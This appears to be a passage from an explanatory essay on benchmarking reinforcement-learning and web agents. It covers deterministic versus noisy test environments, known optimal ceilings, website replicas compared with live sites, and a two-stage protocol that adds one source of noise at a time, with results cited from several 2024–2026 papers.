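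On the vehicle task, PPO did best of the five algorithms tested, but its result was still far from good, with an extra cost about 16 times the optimal cost. An ordinary benchmark would have shown only the ranking. The other four algorithms had extra costs between 5,600 and 14,600 times the optimum, although three of them had received less training than PPO.

The benchmark's second measure, regret, is less reliable. As the paper defines it, regret compares the immediate cost of the agent's action with that of the best action in the same state. The part of the cost that depends on the state cancels out, which leaves only the effort each action takes. An agent that did nothing would therefore appear to beat the optimum.

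These tasks also test only a limited kind of randomness. The noise worsens every policy's performance but never changes which action is best, so an agent doesn't have to weigh risks, as it would when choosing between thin ice and a longer route. A follow-up, *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to tasks with abrupt changes or hidden information. It hides the optimal solution from the learners and uses it only for scoring.

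A second design keeps the task small enough to solve completely. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), a player gathers random evidence for a fixed number of rounds and then makes a final decision. The ceiling comes from working backwards. With no rounds left, the best decision is the answer that is most probable given the evidence. With one round left, the best choice is the sample that leads to the highest expected accuracy afterwards, and so on back to the start. If $c$ is the evidence so far, $h$ the number of rounds left and $Q_h(c,a)$ the expected accuracy after choosing sample $a$, the best achievable accuracy is

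$$V_h(c) = \max_a Q_h(c,a)$$

The ceiling is 41.7% with two rounds and 83.4% with fifteen. A player who scores 40% is therefore almost at the ceiling in the short version but reaches less than half of it in the long one. The calculation uses only evidence that the player has seen, so the ceiling does not assume foresight.

A benchmark can also combine determinism with a known optimal policy. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate artificial control tasks in which only the starting state is random. They create the optimal policy along with each task and reward the agent for staying close to it, so they can measure the error of every action directly. They can also start the agent in states outside the range it trained on and measure how its errors grow with distance from that range.

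### Plain repetition

If none of these methods is available, the evaluator can run the test many times and average the results. This does not require knowing the rules, and it works with physical robots and live websites. But it takes many episodes, and the average does not show why a particular episode failed.

Averaging out luck by repetition can take a very large number of trials. In 2015, four professional poker players played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet according to *AIVAT* the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

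Evaluators can combine these methods, as Ibrahim and colleagues do with shared draws and a known optimum. The table compares what each one needs.

| Method | What the evaluator must know or control | Can it judge a single episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared draws | The simulator's random numbers | It can compare two agents under the same luck, but only while their paths stay similar |
| Subtracting estimated luck | The probabilities of the chance events and an estimate of each state's value | Only if the value estimates are accurate; otherwise only averages |
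| Known ceiling | The best expected score, given what the agent can observe | No, only averages |
| Known value of every action | The full rules, or an environment built for the purpose | Yes, one decision at a time |
| Plain repetition | Nothing, but the test must be repeatable | No, only averages |

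## What determinism costs in realism

A deterministic test leaves out every situation in which an agent has to deal with chance. If people will use the agent in a noisy world, the evaluator needs to know which abilities the test misses and whether good results without noise carry over. Rankings of agents seem to carry over fairly well, but scores do not. For some abilities, the right behaviour in the deterministic test is wrong in the noisy world.

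### Abilities that only chance can test

Starting an agent in a side passage tests only part of its ability to recover from accidents, because the agent has no reason to think it is anywhere else. After a slip in the middle of a route, an agent with memory may carry on as if its last move had worked. Testing whether it checks the results of its moves requires a move that doesn't do what it expected.

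An agent's ability to weigh risks is harder to test. Suppose each move lowers the score by 0.01, falling through ice lowers it by about 1, and a shortcut over ice saves six moves. The shortcut is worth taking if the ice breaks less than about 6% of the time. In a deterministic maze, the ice either always holds or always breaks. An agent that knows which ice holds gets full marks, but the evaluator can't tell whether it would accept a 3% risk and refuse a 20% one.

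Retrying after bad luck is the most awkward case, because removing the randomness changes the best behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this with short text puzzles. In one, an agent has a key and a hammer and must open a locked chest. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few chests the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does, but a failed key looks the same in both cases.

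If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after $k$ failures of the key, is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This gives 5% before the first try, then 21%, 57% and 87% after one, two and three failures. If the agent has one try left, the key succeeds with probability $0.8\,(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds about 0.44. The ideal agent therefore tries the key twice before switching to the hammer.

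If the key never jams, the 0.2 in the formula becomes 0 and a single failure proves that the lock has changed. Trying the key again is then always a mistake. The table shows how often an agent opens the chest if it starts with the key and has time for only two tries.

| Second try | Key jams 20% of the time | Key never jams |
|---|---|---|
| The key again | 91% | 95% |
| The hammer | 81% | 100% |

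An evaluator who tested both habits without noise would pick the wrong one for a world where keys jam. An error in a noiseless test is also an error in a noisy world only if the same action is best in both. This is true of the original slippery maze, where slips make every route riskier without changing the best move on any tile, but not of the chest.

The same problem affects training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models on millions of recorded games, then used reinforcement learning to improve them. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, the models at first chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these rates to 10% and 77%, both closer to the ideal. But it could only reinforce actions that the models already tried and that sometimes succeeded. When the recorded games showed the switch after two failures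 in at most 1 in 232 decisions, the models did not learn it in any of 90 training runs on the standard budget. An agent trained where keys never jam would likewise never see a retry succeed, so it would have no reason to learn to retry.

### Training without noise and testing with it

An agent trained without noise can sometimes still cope with it. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compare such training to learning tennis indoors, where there is no wind to distract from the basics. They built small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, listed every state a game could reach, and calculated the probability of every transition. They then added a small random number to each probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1, so the game could occasionally make a jump that had been impossible before. They drew new noise before each game, at a low or a high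 setting.

Two kinds of agent then played the noisy game. One kind had trained in it, and the other only in the original version. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind. Most of the agents were simple learners that keep a table of values for every state and action.

On one Pac-Man grid, the agent that trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels than the agent that trained with it, the opposite of what one would expect. This held with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring. The agent that trained without noise also did as well or better on the Pong and Breakout grids in the paper's main comparison. The study covers 60 variants of the three games, some of which change the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle instead of adding noise. It reports that the agent trained in a different environment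 from the test environment won in "several cases" but gives no total, so the effect occurs in these games, but how often is unknown.

No policy can beat the best policy for the noisy game, so the agent that trained there must have failed to find it, even though its scores had levelled off. Noise probably made the game harder to learn from a limited number of episodes.

The exceptions fit this explanation. The agent trained with noise tended to do better when the two agents had explored different states and actions. Presumably it had learned what to do in situations the other agent had never encountered, just as a maze agent that slips during training might learn its way around the side passages. However, given how the paper defines the difference in exploration and the difference in reward, its correlations between them have the opposite sign from what this would predict. This may be due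 to an error in a definition, but it weakens the evidence.

The experiment supports training without noise, at least for simple learners with little experience. It does not show that testing without noise is enough, because both agents were tested in the noisy game and the experiment did not check whether a noiseless test would have identified the better one. Even the "noise-free" Pac-Man was not deterministic, because its ghosts moved at random.

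### Kinds of randomness

An agent that copes with one kind of noise may fail under another. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) sorts the uncertainty an agent can face into five types, plus a deterministic baseline, and builds them into four Atari games.

| Type | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Deterministic | Nothing | The agent reads the game's exact state from memory |
| 1. Action-dependent | Whether the agent's action takes effect | A random action replaces the agent's choice 30% of the time |
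| 2.1. Action-independent, random | Events the agent does not control | In Breakout, a hit on a block fails to count 25% of the time |
| 2.2. Concept drift | Whether the rules will stay the same | After 300 steps, part of the ball's path becomes invisible |
| 3.1. Representation | What the picture on the screen means | The standard games, which the agent sees only as images |
| 3.2. Missing information | Facts the agent cannot see | In Boxing, the opponent is invisible 70% of the time |

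Only types 1 and 2.1 of the five are stochastic transitions with fixed probabilities, so making transitions deterministic would not affect the other three. A test that adds only sticky actions covers only type 1.

Barsainyan and colleagues trained two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, in each version of each game. Both learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and use its predictions to improve their policies. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

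| Game | Condition | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Standard | 60.7 | 24.2 |
| Breakout | Random actions | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Breakout | Hits that fail to count | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | Standard | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Boxing | Random actions | 39.3 | 29.5 |
| Boxing | Score and clock hidden | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 562 | 1,016 |
| BankHeist | Random actions | 198 | 128 |
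| BankHeist | City blocks often hidden | 850 | 43 |

Random actions hurt both STORM and DreamerV3 in all three games (Boxing, BankHeist and Breakout). Hiding the score and clock in Boxing made almost no difference. In BankHeist, where the player drives around cities robbing banks, STORM outscored DreamerV3 in the standard game but almost completely failed when the city blocks were often hidden. With three runs per condition, many of the smaller differences could be luck. Even DreamerV3's large lead in standard Breakout is uncertain, because its score there has a standard deviation of 41.9.

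The drops in score also include losses no agent could avoid. If a quarter of hits in Breakout earn nothing, even a perfect player earns about a quarter less per hit. STORM's score fell by 32%, not much more than that, while DreamerV3's fell by 77%.

A high score under noise can be misleading too. With the city blocks hidden, DreamerV3 stayed near the city gates, moved from city to city and robbed nearby banks. This strategy avoided the difficulty, so the score doesn't show that the agent can drive through a city it cannot see.

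Barsainyan and colleagues also tested whether the world models' predictions reflected the noise. In one version of BankHeist, the game moves the player to another city with probability 0.001 at each step. They repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in this version and in the standard one. The observed variance was about 300 higher in the noisy version, but the variance the models predicted rose by about 0.01 or less. The models apparently predicted the noisy game as if it were the standard one. The test covered only one action in one game, though, and with about one jump per 1,000 steps, the whole increase in observed variance may come from one or two jumps.

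### The case for deterministic environments for language-model agents

Agents built on language models work on websites that change their search results, load slowly and sometimes fail. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that companies should make these environments deterministic for agents instead of waiting for agents to cope with the noise. Their definition of determinism is broader than deterministic transitions and requires consistent answers, rankings by relevance alone, facts that an agent can check independently, and a limit on response times.

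Their main argument is about long tasks. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the environment responds correctly at one step. If the steps are independent and the agent gets only one attempt at each, a task of $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most

$$\delta^k$$

For a six-step purchase, this is 53% if $\delta$ is 0.9 and 26% if $\delta$ is 0.8. The slippery maze follows the same rule.

The calculation depends heavily on the ban on retries. With two attempts at each step, the success rate for $\delta = 0.9$ rises from 53% to 94%. Ding and Wang reply that time, cost and limits on requests leave agents few retries. A stronger reply would be that an agent retries only if it notices the failure, and a wrong price can look correct.

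The formula also supports making environments correct more than making them deterministic. A shop that always quotes the same wrong price is deterministic, but its $\delta$ is 0. Ding and Wang acknowledge this distinction, although their paper's title blurs it.

*Grounded Scaling*, a position paper, names five kinds of business that should attract investment if its argument is right, including deterministic interfaces and services that verify facts for agents. Both authors work for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces of the kind they favour, though they declare no financial relationship with any company they mention. Their forecasts therefore deserve some caution. They also propose a useful experiment, which would replace correct responses in an existing benchmark with plausible wrong ones at five rates and test whether success falls as the formula predicts. They give no results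 from it.

If companies rebuilt their websites this way, a deterministic test would become realistic. Until then, agents have to notice when something goes wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to tell several people their passwords were invalid. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the command failed and the screen still showed the chat with Mike. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike.

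The command failed because the agent had written it incorrectly, not because of bad luck. But a technical glitch would have produced the same screen, and the agent's second mistake, not looking at the screen, would have been just as serious. Zhang and colleagues make such moments repeatable by saving everything the agent has seen up to that point and asking for its next action. Every agent then faces the same surprise, and the evaluator doesn't have to wait for it to happen. This works well when the right response is obvious, as it is here, but less well for the locked chest, because a single saved failure doesn't show how often keys jam.

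### Website replicas and live websites

The most direct way to find out what a controlled test leaves out is to run the same agents in the real setting, but this is difficult on live websites. *WebHarbor* (2026), which introduces a set of 153 website replicas, reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live benchmark and that website changes had made 22% of the tasks in another out of date. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site mixes the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions.

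The table compares four agents' success rates on live websites and on replicas of the same sites. The replicas run offline, and the evaluator can reset them to the same starting state each time.

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

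The agents rank in the same order in both columns, though with only four agents this would happen by chance one time in 24. The gaps between their scores differ considerably. GPT-5.1 trailed the larger Qwen model by 10.5 points on live sites but by only 1.7 on the replicas, so an evaluator who used only the replicas would have thought them nearly equal.

*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores on replicas to fewer outdated pages and access restrictions. If that is the whole explanation, the replicas measure the agents' abilities more accurately than the live sites do. But the replicas are also simpler, with static substitutes for some interactive maps and live displays. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which also uses deterministic websites, lists other features that such sites lack, including personalised recommendations and pages that load piece by piece. Comparing scores on replicas and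 live sites can't separate the effects of obstacles that are unfair to the agent from the effects of those that a good agent should handle.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) also found, in a smaller comparison, that three models ranked in the same order on simulated and real sites. GPT-5 succeeded on 48.3% of tasks on simulated sites and 31.4% on real ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o came last on both. The real and simulated tasks were different, so the drops in success rate are weak evidence about realism.

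Training on replicas also worked well. Two agents started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used the same learning method, but one trained on replicas and the other on live sites. On two live benchmarks, the replica-trained agent averaged 75.8% and the other 70.6%. This resembles the result of Bono and colleagues, but the absence of noise may not explain the higher score, because the replicas also offered tasks that live training seldom includes, such as logging in and making bookings. The comparison also rests on only one trained agent of each kind.

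### A two-stage protocol

An evaluator can combine the advantages of both settings by testing first without noise and then adding one source of noise at a time. In the first stage, transitions are deterministic and the levels are new to the agent. If the other conditions for blaming the agent hold, every failure contains an error that the evaluator can look for. In the second stage, the evaluator repeats the same levels with only one change, such as a 5% chance of slipping.

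A lower score in the second stage is not yet evidence of a weakness, because noise can also lower the ceiling. Let $J(\eta)$ be the agent's expected success rate at noise level $\eta$, and $C(\eta)$ the best possible one. The share of the achievable successes that the agent gets is

$$E(\eta) = \frac{J(\eta)}{C(\eta)}$$

The table applies this to three agents on 8-move levels.

| Agent | What a slip does | Score without slips | Score with 5% slips | Ceiling with slips | $E$ without slips | $E$ with slips |
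|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Ends in a pit | 100% | 66% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Walks into a pit on 15% of levels | Ends in a pit | 85% | 56% | 66% | 85% | 85% |
| Cannot find its way back | Leads to a side passage | 100% | 66% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

The first stage reveals the second agent's flaw, and the noise adds nothing to that finding. The third agent looks perfect in the first stage, and its flaw shows up only in the second.

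Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *StressWeb*. They built ten deterministic websites with 149 tasks, tested eight language models on them, and repeated the tasks under six disturbances, one at a time. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it passed during its tasks.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | 54% |
| Clutter in the page's code | 50% |
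| Actions fail at random 35% of the time | 46% |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | 26% |

Nobody can calculate the highest achievable score on these websites, but people passed every checkpoint in every condition. When actions failed at random, people needed 10.3 steps on average instead of 7.0. Repeating each failed action until it worked would take about 10.8 steps, so retrying was enough to overcome this disturbance. The models' lower scores are therefore mostly due to their own errors, although some models may have run out of steps while still making progress. Each run ended after 100 steps, and the models used about 62 even without any disturbance.

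The largest drop came from a button that always needed a double click. This is as deterministic as a button that needs a single click, but the models expected single clicks and often failed to adapt. Clean tests may be unrealistic largely because they lack surprises, which an evaluator can add without adding randomness.

The first stage predicted the ranking under random failures well. Of the 28 pairs of models, 26 were in the same order in both conditions. When buttons needed a double click without warning, 22 pairs kept their order, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to seventh. These results are better evidence that rankings carry over than the comparisons with live sites, because they cover more models and the tasks stay the same. However, they cover only these websites, and the models' scores without noise were far from perfect. The first stage could not have ranked the models if they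 had all scored near 100%.

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added simulated network and server failures to three existing benchmarks and found large drops in agents' success rates. *WebForge* (2026) adds cookie notices and network delays to its generated websites, and *TimeWarp* (2026) offers several versions of the same site so evaluators can test how agents cope with a redesign.

The second stage is more informative with several levels of noise than with one. In the locked-chest puzzle, the ideal number of tries with the key is one if the key jams 5% of the time, two if it jams 20%, and four if it jams 50%. An agent that always tries twice would look ideal at 20%, and only the other levels would show that it does not adjust.

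Adding disturbances one at a time shows which ones an agent handles badly, but it can miss problems that arise only in combination. An agent may cope with pop-ups and with failed clicks, yet get stuck when the click that should close a pop-up fails. Bai and colleagues did not test combinations. Testing every possible pair of their disturbances would take about 2,100 more runs for each model, twice as many as the original test. An evaluator who can't do that many runs could test only the pairs that are likely to occur together in use.
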